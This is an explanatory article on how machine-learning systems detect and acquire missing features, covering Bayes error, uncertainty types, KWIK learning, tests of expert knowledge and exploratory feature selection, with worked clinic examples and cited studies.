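# Asking People for the Information a Model Is Missing

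## What is a model missing when it lacks a feature?

Machine-learning systems make predictions from recorded facts, and some fail because those facts are the same for cases the system has to tell apart. For example, two patients with different diseases may have the same recorded age, temperature and cough. No model can distinguish them from these facts alone, and recording the same facts about more patients will not help. Researchers have built systems that ask people for the missing information. Some ask for a new kind of fact to record, some for a fact about one particular case, and some for a concern that the system's goal leaves out.

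### Features, labels and confidence

Most of this work is in supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases whose answers people already know. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses a small table about weather and exam results as an example. Each row is one case. Temperature, humidity and air pressure are the features, the recorded properties that a model uses to predict. The test score is the label, or answer. A feature value is the reading for one case, such as the temperature of 15 in the first row. When the label is a category, such as "spam" or the name of a disease, the categories are called classes.

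Training searches for a rule that links features to labels. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes this as choosing, from a set of possible rules, the one with the lowest average error on the training cases. Users want a low error on new cases, but nobody can measure that in advance, so the program uses the error on the training cases instead.

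Many models also output a confidence. Google gives the example of a spam filter that returns 0.72 for an email, meaning it estimates a 72% chance that the email is spam. Designers can set a threshold below which the model declines to predict (abstention), or have it hand the whole decision to a person (deferral). Both depend on the confidence being accurate. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that the scores of modern neural networks often fail to match how frequently the networks are right, and tend to stay high even for cases far from the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

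### Two hundred identical records

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with identical records. Of these, 120 have disease A and 80 have disease B. A fixed rule that uses only the record must give all 200 the same answer. The best answer is A, which is right for 120 patients, or 60%. Guessing at random, with A 60% of the time and B 40%, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose the clinic adds 20,000 patients with the same record and the same mix of diseases. The standard error of the 60% figure falls from about 3.5 percentage points to about a third of a point, but the best rule still answers A and is still wrong for four patients in ten.

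A scan changes this. Suppose it is positive for 72 of the 80 patients with disease B and 12 of the 120 with disease A.

| Scan result | Disease A | Disease B | Best answer | Patients it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12 | 72 | B | 72 |
| Negative | 108 | 8 | A | 108 |

With one more column of data and the same number of patients as before, the new rule is right for 180 patients out of 200, or 90%.

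The best achievable error is the lowest error that any rule could reach with the features it has. Textbooks call it the Bayes error. To compute it, take each distinct record x, note that the best rule picks the commonest class among cases with that record, and average what remains:

best achievable error = average over x of [1 − (share of the commonest class among cases with record x)]

Without the scan, all 200 patients have the same record, and the error rate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. With the scan, there are two distinct records. The positive group contributes 12 errors and the negative group 8, so the error rate falls to 20/200 = 0.10. Another feature might eliminate the remaining 20 errors, but it is possible that none would.

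Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to numerical outcomes in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They call people with the same values on every feature "observationally identical" and split a model's average squared error into two parts: the variance of outcomes within each group of identical people, and the squared distance between the model's prediction and the group's true average. Training on more cases reduces only the second part. If disease B counts as 1 and disease A as 0, the variance among the clinic's patients is 0.24 without the scan and about 0.09 with it.

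### Three other shortages

Low accuracy does not prove that a feature is missing. The clinic might instead have too few examples, a problem it can fix by collecting more records. If it had seen only five of these patients, there would be about a 32% chance that three or more had disease B. The program would then learn to answer B and be right for only 40% of later patients.

A model can also be too simple to capture the pattern in its data. Suppose disease B is associated with temperatures both well above and well below normal, but the model can apply only a single cut-off. The record already contains the information needed, so a more flexible model would capture the pattern without a new column.

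Blank entries are easier to mistake for a missing feature. If the clinic scanned 150 of the 200 patients, the scan column has 50 gaps, but the learner can still estimate from the 150 how useful a scan is. Statisticians often fill such gaps with estimates from the other columns, which is called imputation. That wouldn't help here because the other columns are identical, so someone would have to scan the remaining 50 patients. When a feature is missing, nobody has recorded the property for any case, so nobody can judge from the data how useful it would be, and perhaps nobody has thought of it.

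The usual accounting, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) sets it out for classifiers, is a sum:

error of the trained model = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

Estimation error is the gap between the trained model and the best model of its type, and more examples shrink it. Approximation error is the gap between that best model and the best model of any type, and a richer type of model shrinks it. The Bayes error changes only when the features change. This breakdown has no separate term for blank entries. Similarly, Heiss and colleagues say that imputation does not always fit the field's standard division of uncertainty into two kinds.

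Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the question about the word. Many authors call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", which can mislead. By that usage, the clinic's 40% error was irreducible, even though a scan later removed three quarters of it.

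Several authors have objected to the word "irreducible" for this reason. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate once a second is added, and they conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are meaningful only relative to a fixed setting. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses match on both but differ in outcome, and adding location explains much of the difference. Yan and Rahal, in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), likewise treat "irreducible" as relative to current models and current information. Researchers also disagree about whether the term covers the error of a weak model. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), one school counts whatever error remains within the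 chosen type of model, and another counts only what no model could predict because the data lack the features. The best achievable error follows the narrower usage and always refers to a stated set of features.

### When no single feature is missing

New features also require more examples. Ten yes-or-no columns allow 1,024 different records, so a dataset of 200 patients would have no examples of most of them, and a program cannot learn the most common disease for a record it has never seen. Adding columns lowers the best achievable error or leaves it unchanged, but it also makes that error harder to reach.

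Lundberg and colleagues found both problems in a real data set. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 features, which a long-running study had collected between the children's birth and age nine. They had 2,121 training cases. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child had done much better or much worse than the model predicted.

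The researchers found features that the model lacked. A girl they call Lola had a predicted grade average of 3.04 but reached 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother's life was in disorder, and her grandparents had supplied an address in a better school's area. No column in the data recorded this support. For another girl, Hennessey, the data had a relevant column, but it was too coarse. The lowest answer available about her mother was "not very close", and their relationship was far worse than that. Bella's father died after she was nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded his death.

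In the interviews, the team did not find a small set of extra features that they thought would have improved prediction much overall. The missing information differed from child to child. This is the interviewers' judgement from 40 families, and nobody retrained a model to test it. The score of 0.19 also does not establish the best achievable error, since 2,121 cases are very few for so many columns. Still, the clinic's scan is a fortunate case, because a large error that more data will not fix may have hundreds of small causes rather than one that a person can name.

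### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Papers on these problems often borrow the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, the former American defence secretary, who meant the things we don't know we don't know. The phrase has two main meanings in this literature.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses "unknown unknown" for a mistake that a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines the term the same way and gives the example of a program trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may rely on colour alone and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. More recent work, such as *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), still uses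 the term this way. A plainer name for such a mistake is a confident error. A mistake on a case that the model marked as uncertain, which these papers call a "known unknown", is a low-confidence error.

Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, describe hidden classes, which are categories present in the training data but labelled as something else because the recorded features could not reveal them. In their example, community health centres without a CT scanner see patients with a cough and breathlessness. Some have lung cancer, but the staff cannot detect it and record asthma or pneumonia instead. A model trained on those records has no class for lung cancer.

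The model that misclassifies white dogs needs no new feature. Nose shape and whiskers were already in its data, so correct labels for some white dogs would repair it. But labels will not repair the health centre's model if they come from staff who see the same records and make the same mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the existing features are informative enough to characterise the errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that they are not, and treat high-confidence predictions as safe.

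That last assumption can fail. Suppose nobody at the clinic had heard of disease B, so the staff wrote "A" for all 200 patients. A model trained on those labels would match every record and make its predictions with full confidence, but it would be wrong for 80 patients. Those 80 would be both a hidden class and a set of confident errors.

The phrase also has related meanings. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) applies it to classes entirely absent from training, such as an animal that appears in no training picture. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses it for any gap in a model's knowledge that the model does not detect. Because the phrase has so many meanings, "confident error" and "hidden class" are safer terms.

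### What to ask a person for

In ordinary labelling, a person looks at a case as recorded and supplies the answer. Active learning, a common way to reduce this work, typically picks the cases where the model is least certain. This fails for the 200 patients. The model is only 60% confident about them, so active learning would keep selecting patients with this same record. We would pay a doctor to diagnose each one, and the diagnoses would still split between A and B in the same proportion.

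A doctor could instead name a new feature, such as a scan that might separate the two diseases. This answer supplies the heading for a new column in the data, which applies to every patient. Naming a feature takes some understanding of why the cases differ, which a person who can only recognise the right label may not have. The scan is a candidate feature until someone has collected its values and tested them. Exploratory machine learning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is one way to choose among candidates when the budget, the number of values the learner can collect, is small.

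Asking someone for a feature value fills in one missing entry in the data, such as the current patient's scan result. Answering requires access to the patient and the scanner, but little understanding of the model. The answer helps only if the model has already learned what a scan result implies, so someone must have named the feature and recorded it for earlier patients.

A person may also judge where the model fails, by producing a case or describing a type of case that it gets wrong. Attenberg and colleagues asked crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks and usually have no training in the subject, to find web pages that a hate-speech filter would misjudge. Labelling random pages is a poor substitute because fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. A firm would have to pay for more than 1,000 labels to find a single example, which the filter might already have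 caught. Labelling the pages the filter is uncertain about finds borderline cases but misses its confident errors. When a worker finds a confident error, it shows that something is wrong in that region of the data, but it may not show whether the cure is a few more labels or a feature that nobody has recorded.

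## How can a learner tell that it is missing something?

In the clinic example, we know about the scan, so we can trace most of the 40% error to its absence. But a program trained on the clinic's records has only those records and their labels. A feature may be missing if error stops falling as cases accumulate, if the model has low confidence on a large group of cases, or if cases with identical records have different labels. All of these patterns can have other causes.

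### Patterns in the data

To draw a learning curve, researchers train the same model on larger and larger samples and plot its performance on cases they held back from training. If performance is still improving, more cases will help. If it has gone flat, a shortage of cases is probably not the problem.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one version, researchers could train models on government records of about 4 million people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and raises fewer false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The best model scored 0.59, and training on more than about 100,000 cases improved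 it only marginally.

A model that is too simple also produces a flat curve, so it helps to try very different models. A set of decision trees won the Dutch competition, while a neural network trained on sequences of life events and a language model adapted to the task both scored 0.57. The five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported a similar pattern for the American families described earlier. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Such shared errors make a weak model a less likely explanation, although different models can share a weakness.

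The Dutch records lacked a useful feature. Another version of the task used a survey, with known outcomes for only 987 training cases, that had asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only the answers about intentions had an F1 score of 0.64, and the best survey model scored 0.76. More of the people in the survey had a child, which raises F1, and when the researchers corrected for this, the best score fell to 0.63, no longer clearly above 0.59. But when they tested the survey and records models on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error. The flat curve for the government records could not have shown that intentions were the missing feature, which the researchers could see because the survey had asked about them.

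Poor scores are harder to interpret without a learning curve. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the American families and trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. A score of 0 is equivalent to predicting the average for everyone. The median score was 0.03, and 31% of outcomes scored zero or less. The data had more than 15,000 features and 2,121 families, so the low scores could come from missing features, chance or too few cases.

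Low confidence shows which cases a learner has trouble with. Exploratory machine learning, for instance, uses a model that abstains on uncertain cases and treats them as a reason to look for new features. But a model may also be uncertain because it has seen few similar cases, and collecting more can show whether that is the reason. Early on, confidence is also a poor guide to whether a new feature helps. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, an extra feature increases the uncertainty due to ignorance, so a good one may raise confidence only after the learner has collected many of its values.

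Identical records with different labels are the most direct evidence of a missing feature, since no rule can get both cases right. But one of the labels may be wrong. If a doctor misdiagnoses one of two identical patients, a new feature will not fix the conflict. This evidence disappears when there are many features. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that 12,942 features, even if each were a yes-or-no answer, would allow 2 to the power of 12,942 different records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No two children are likely to match, however many important features the survey omitted.

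### Chance looks the same as a missing feature

Return to the clinic's patients with identical records, 60% of whom have disease A. Perhaps this is pure chance, and every such patient has a 60% probability of A. Or perhaps a scan that nobody has performed would be positive for 42% of them, of whom one in seven has A, and negative for 58%, of whom 27 in 29 have A. The overall probability of A is then

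0.42 × 1/7 + 0.58 × 27/29 = 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.60

If the patients are independent, a particular sequence of diagnoses with *a* cases of A and *b* cases of B has probability 0.6^*a* × 0.4^*b* under both accounts. The clinic therefore cannot use its data to tell the two accounts apart, no matter how many patients it adds or what algorithm it uses. The same would be true if a hidden gene determined the disease perfectly.

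Separating chance from missing information requires knowledge from outside the table. Sivak and colleagues used reproductive medicine. They simulated a population in which having a child depended only on three features (age, partnership and intentions) and on chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A model given all three features scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on simulated data matched to the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to contraceptive failure. The best model on the real data scored 0.76, so these kinds of chance do not explain the whole shortfall. The rest may come from missing features, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance, such as losing a job or meeting a partner. They add that genetic or environmental data might predict some of what they simulated as chance.

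### Programs that can answer "I don't know"

Some learning programs can decline to predict and come with a mathematical guarantee about the predictions they do make. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a standard version, known as KWIK. The program receives cases one at a time, possibly in the least helpful order. For each case it either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be within ε of the truth. It may also answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

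The simplest KWIK program keeps a list of candidate rules. When all the remaining rules agree on a case, it outputs their shared prediction. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and deletes every rule that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a program that starts with N rules can output "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

Li's team gives the example of a bar where one customer always starts a fight unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With three customers, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the program needs to say "I don't know" at most five times.

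This guarantee assumes that the true rule is on the list, and a missing feature can break that assumption. Suppose Ann is the troublemaker, but only on nights when the bar shows a football match, which nobody records. On the first night there is no match and Ann is alone. The rules give different predictions, so the program answers "I don't know". No fight occurs, and the program deletes both rules in which Ann is the troublemaker. The next night Ben is alone, again without a fight, and the program deletes both rules in which Ben is the troublemaker. In the two remaining rules, the troublemaker is Cal. When Cal comes in alone, the program predicts a fight and is wrong. When Ann comes in alone on a match night, it predicts no fight and is wrong again. Because it didn't answer "I don't know" on either night, it never receives the answers that would correct its predictions.

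In principle, a program could detect the problem by running out of rules, since Li and colleagues note that an empty list means the true rule was never on it. But this cannot happen in the bar, where there are only two possible answers. The program sees an answer only when its remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them must have predicted that answer. With more possible answers, the list can become empty, provided the answers contain no noise. Some robots use a related check. They look for human corrections that none of their candidate goals explains well.

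When answers are noisy, a program may instead estimate a probability. Li's team shows that a program can estimate the bias of a coin after (1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) "I don't know" answers. An estimate within five percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 95% probability (δ = 0.05) takes 738 of them. For the clinic's identical patients, the program would request 738 diagnoses, settle on a figure close to 60%, and never ask about that record again. It would meet its guarantee without bringing the clinic any closer to ordering a scan.

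Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, later relaxed the assumption that some rule on the list is exactly right, and found that learning could become substantially slower even on simple problems. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that their version still requires a known limit on how far the best available rule is from the truth. A designer who has never thought of the scan has no good way to set that limit. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a program can consult a mentor and needs to do so less and less often, but the designer must specify in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor acts on something the program has no column for, the set may not include the mentor's policy.

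### Errors that give no warning

The clinic's missing scan leaves a visible 60/40 split, but a misleading feature can remove that sign too. In the earlier example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the training pictures show black dogs and white and brown cats. A model that uses colour makes no errors on these pictures, however many more of the same kind are added. Its confidence is high throughout, and no two animals of the same colour have different labels. If a KWIK program's rules all relied on colour, its rules would soon all label a white dog a cat.

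Test pictures would not reveal the problem if they came from the same source as the training pictures. The first evidence of it would be a correctly labelled white dog, which someone would have to find elsewhere. If colour were the only recorded feature, the model would also need another feature.

### Testing whether experts know something the data omit

Doctors, teachers and others who deal with cases directly may have information that the records lack, but comparing their accuracy with a model's is a poor way to find out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes an outcome that is the sum of two quantities plus some noise. An algorithm has only one of the quantities but uses its exact value. An expert can observe both but considers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be more accurate even though the expert has information it lacks.

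Their test instead compares cases that look the same to the model:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case receives the judgement meant for the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate how often the shuffled judgements do at least as well as the real ones, counting ties as half.

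If the expert uses only the recorded features, any difference between their judgements of two cases with identical features is noise, and swapping those judgements should reduce errors as often as it adds them. If shuffling judgements within such pairs nearly always adds errors, the expert's judgements reflect something that affects the outcome but is missing from the records.

Alur's team applied this test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess them with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine features, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The team treated a decision to hospitalise a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment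 to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after going home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

The doctors hospitalised 86% of patients. They admitted 99% of those who went on to have a bad outcome but sent home only 24% of the rest, so 55% of their decisions were right. If they had instead hospitalised everyone with a score above 1, they would have admitted 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, and 60% of their decisions would have been right. A hospital might conclude from these figures that the doctors add nothing to the score.

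The test suggested the opposite. A pair is informative only if exactly one patient had a bad outcome and the doctors hospitalised exactly one of the two. The doctors were then either right about both patients or wrong about both.

| Pairs tested | Right about both | Wrong about both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
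| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first four rows, the patients in every pair matched exactly on all nine features. Of 1,000 such pairs, 44 were informative, and the doctors were right in 42 of them. If the doctors had used only the nine features, getting 42 right would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin. In the last row, 265 of the pairs were not exact matches.

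This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information beyond the nine features, but it does not identify that information. Alur's team suggests blood thinners as one possibility, because they can worsen bleeding and the score does not include them. The test also assumes that the doctors' decisions do not affect the outcome. They might here, because a patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment, which counts as a bad outcome, when the same patient might have recovered at home. That would make the doctors look better informed than they were. The team argues that the problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and because the data include patients who went home and later returned.

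A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test can find only information that the experts already use. The staff at the health centres without CT scanners could not recognise lung cancer, so swapping their judgements within pairs might change nothing even though the records lacked the feature that mattered.

### When no two cases match

Pairing works for nine features but not for an X-ray with thousands of pixels. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that a chosen set of models cannot tell apart. In such a group, every model f in the set satisfies

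|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where X is the record, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so a value near zero means that the model's predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcomes in that group. If an expert's judgement Ŷ does covary with the outcomes there, it adds something. Alur's team proves that a simple formula using that judgement has an average squared error at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α below that of any model in the set.

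For the clinic's 200 identical patients, α is zero. Suppose a doctor examines them and judges that 84 have disease B, and 72 of those 84 do, which matches the scan. The covariance is 72/200 − 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.192, so by the formula, the squared error must fall by at least 0.147 from its original 0.24. It actually falls by about 0.151.

The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models that looked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared three other radiologists with the models. Over all 500 images, these three did no better than the models. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung on 148 of the images (29.6%), and in this group the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without the condition, while missing 16%, 27% and 7% of those with it.

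The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so this result does not reveal a missing feature. They must have read the images in a way the models did not, which points to a shortcoming in the models. Some of their advantage might also come from being scored against other radiologists' votes. To interpret a positive result, we need to know what the experts could see.

In a second experiment, people did have more information than the models. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The models used only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The researchers' model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human judges. Yet human guesses helped to predict success among photographs that the model scored alike. The photographs probably contained useful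 information outside the 33 features, but the researchers ruled out only small decision trees as a way to get the same information from those features. A more flexible model might have extracted some of it.

### Interviewing the people behind the errors

Statistical tests can show that information exists without identifying it. Lundberg and colleagues used interviews to look for the causes of individual prediction errors. An earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), explains how they chose families. In each of three cities, they divided children into those with low, middle and high predicted grades. From each group they chose the child who most exceeded the prediction, the child who fell furthest below it, and three others at random from across the range of errors. They planned to interview 45 families and interviewed 40. The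 person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the family towards a convenient explanation.

The researchers separated unmeasured features from other causes by considering when something had happened and whether the survey had a column for it. The survey data stopped at age nine, so no extra question in it could have captured later events. Charles, for example, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother stopped this. Lola already had a helpful neighbour by age nine, but the survey had no column for that support, so the team classed it as an unmeasured feature. The team classed Hennessey's relationship with her mother as an imperfectly measured feature because the survey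 did have a column for it.

The team could not tell from the interviews how much error came from having too few cases, so it relied on arithmetic. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children.

The explanations are less certain than the categories. The families knew how the children had turned out, and it is easy to find a plausible cause afterwards. Other children with equally helpful neighbours may have had poor grades. To find out whether adding support from neighbours as a feature improves prediction, researchers would have to record it for many children, including those whose grades the model already predicts well.

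## How does a learner choose which new feature to collect?

Recording help from neighbours for many families would cost money, and it is only one of many features researchers might try. The clinic would face a similar choice if its doctors suggested eight tests and nobody knew which, if any, separates disease A from disease B. Ordinary feature selection compares columns that already contain values, so it cannot choose among the eight tests before their results are collected.

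Zhang and colleagues developed exploratory machine learning for cases like their example of health centres without a CT scanner, where staff record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. The designer supplies a list of K candidate features and a budget of B feature values. The learner uses the budget to record the candidates for some past patients, picks the most useful candidate and trains a new model with it. The new model has to tell asthma from pneumonia and identify patients who have neither.

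Zhang's team recommends suspecting a hidden class only after more cases and other algorithms have failed to help. In their example, the operators of an aircraft detector log a new type of aircraft as an old one, and suspect that a new type exists only when the detector performs poorly.

Low confidence alone does not show that a case belongs to the hidden class. The health centre's model may have low confidence about a cancer patient because neither of its labels is right, or about an asthma patient because the record also fits pneumonia. The procedure therefore treats every low-confidence case as a possible member of the hidden class and collects more information.

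### Setting a price for abstention

The procedure begins with a model that can abstain. The program learns two functions together. Function h predicts one of the two known classes, and g determines whether the model answers or abstains. The penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and θ for an abstention, where θ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that the designer sets.

If the more likely class has probability p, answering has an average loss of 1 − p and abstaining has a loss of θ, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 1 − θ. With θ = 0.3, the cut-off is 70%. For the clinic's 200 identical patients, answering "A" has an average loss of 0.40 and abstaining has a loss of 0.30, so the best model abstains on all of them. A smaller θ produces more abstentions and more accurate answers. With θ above 0.5, a model would never abstain, because one of two classes always has a probability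 of at least 50%.

This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from one value to another as the model changes. The program minimises a substitute without jumps:

max{1 + ½(g − y·h), θ(1 − g/(1 − 2θ)), 0}

The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the sign of h gives the predicted class, and the model answers when g is positive. The substitute loss is never smaller than the real loss, so if the substitute is low, the real loss must be low too.

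In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the original model's threshold by cross-validation (training on part of the data and checking on the rest). They required 95% of the model's confident predictions to be correct. If a model must abstain on too many cases to reach the desired accuracy, the learner starts looking for a new feature.

### Scoring a candidate

A candidate feature's score is the lowest average loss that any model allowed to abstain could reach with that feature added. This is the best achievable error from the clinic example, except that each abstention now adds to the loss.

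Without the scan, the clinic's lowest loss at θ = 0.3 is 0.30, which it gets by abstaining on every patient. A useless test would leave that loss unchanged. With the scan, the best answer is right for 86% of patients who test positive and 93% of those who test negative. Both figures are above the 70% cut-off, so the best model never abstains, and its loss equals its error rate, 0.10.

The learner cannot compute these scores exactly because it has no values for the candidates. It collects the candidates' values for a sample of past patients, trains an abstaining model on that sample, and estimates the score from the model's loss on the same sample. Scoring a model on its own training data makes it look better than it is, and this bias can be larger for a candidate with many columns.

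### Dividing the budget

Suppose the clinic has eight candidate tests and can afford 2,400 results. Under uniform allocation, it performs each test on 300 past patients and keeps the test that gives the lowest loss. It discards the other 2,100 results it paid for and has only 300 patients on which to train the new model.

Median elimination wastes less by dropping the worse half of the candidate features after each round of collecting results. Narrowing eight candidates to one takes three rounds, with 800 results in each. The technique comes from the study of bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find the best of several machines by playing them.

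| Round | Tests remaining | New patients per test | Running total per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

The winning test gets 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 results, more than twice as many as under uniform allocation. In general, the winner receives about B/log₂K values instead of B/K. In the 2020 version by Zhang and colleagues, every case sampled in a round gets a value for every remaining candidate, so the tests are compared on the same patients.

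The drawback is that the first cut relies on only 100 patients. An error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with 100 patients and 2.6 points with 300. But the best test stays in if it scores among the top four, so the clinic drops it only if at least four worse tests happen to score better.

Zhang's team first tried median elimination on artificial data. They generated 300 points in three overlapping classes and hid the one column that separated them. In that column, the two known classes lay on opposite sides, with the hidden class between them. The nine candidate features were versions of the hidden column, some nearly complete and others retaining little of its information. The method could collect 540 values, 20% of all those possible. Over 50 repetitions, it concentrated on collecting values for the more informative candidates.

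### Keeping the original model's confident answers

The new model has a better feature but usually fewer cases to learn from, because the learner could afford the feature for only some of them. It can therefore be worse than the original. The third part of the procedure, the cascade, combines the two:

1. The original model answers every case on which it is confident.
2. The remaining cases go to the new model, which also uses the new feature and answers those on which it is confident.
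3. The procedure assigns whatever is left to the hidden class.

In principle, the leftover cases could go through further rounds with further features, until people who inspect them agree that they belong to a hidden class, but Zhang's team built a cascade of only two layers. The cascade would save money after training, since the health centre would need to scan only the patients on whom the original model abstains.

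"Hidden class" is just the procedure's name for a final abstention. If an asthma patient still looks like a pneumonia patient after the scan, the procedure also puts that patient in the hidden class. A doctor would have to examine the group to find out whether its members have anything in common.

### The cost of not knowing the best feature

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the search can cost. If someone told the learner which candidate was best, it could spend the whole budget on that one, and the part of its error that comes from having too few values would shrink in proportion to 1/√B. When it has to search among K candidates with uniform allocation, the limit is

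loss of the new model − lowest possible loss with the best candidate ≤ C × √(K/B) + approximation error

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where C depends on δ and the type of model. The approximation error is the part that a richer type of model would reduce.

Not knowing the best feature therefore multiplies the first term by √K, which is about 2.8 for eight candidates. To match the guarantee from 2,400 values of a known best feature, the clinic would need eight times as many values, or 19,200. Under some further technical conditions, median elimination reduces the factor from √K to √(log K). With a base-2 logarithm, that is about 1.7 for eight candidates, although the constants in such limits are too loose for planning a real budget.

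The proof divides the gap into three parts. First, the chosen candidate's model may do worse on new cases than on its sample. Second, the best candidate's model may do worse than the best possible one. The third part is the difference between the two models' scores on their samples, which cannot add to the gap because the learner chose the candidate with the lowest score. The K/B appears because each model learned from B/K cases.

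Zhang's team also writes that uniform allocation finds the best feature with high probability, but the theorem only ensures that the resulting model will be nearly as good as one using the best feature. If two tests are almost equally useful, the learner may pick either. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the model will be any good, because the inequality still holds when all eight tests are useless.

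The loss in the theorem also measures agreement with the recorded labels. These labels are wrong for the cancer patients, so the theorem does not guarantee that the new model will find those patients.

### Six ways to measure a handwritten digit

The main test used 2,000 images of handwritten digits, for which other researchers had already computed six sets of measurements. The largest sets contain more than 200 numbers per image, and the smallest, which describes basic shape, contains six. Zhang and colleagues used one set as the original features and treated each of the other five as a candidate, so each "candidate feature" here is a whole group of columns.

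They put three digits in each of two known classes and three more in a hidden class, and labelled each hidden-class image at random as one of the known classes. They trained the learner on 600 images and repeated the experiment 50 times with different groupings and samples. The model was correct on a hidden-class image if it assigned the image to the hidden class.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The budget is a share of the 3,000 values needed to record all five candidates for all 600 images.

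| Original measurements | No new feature | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Pixel averages | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Karhunen–Loève coefficients | 86.9 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
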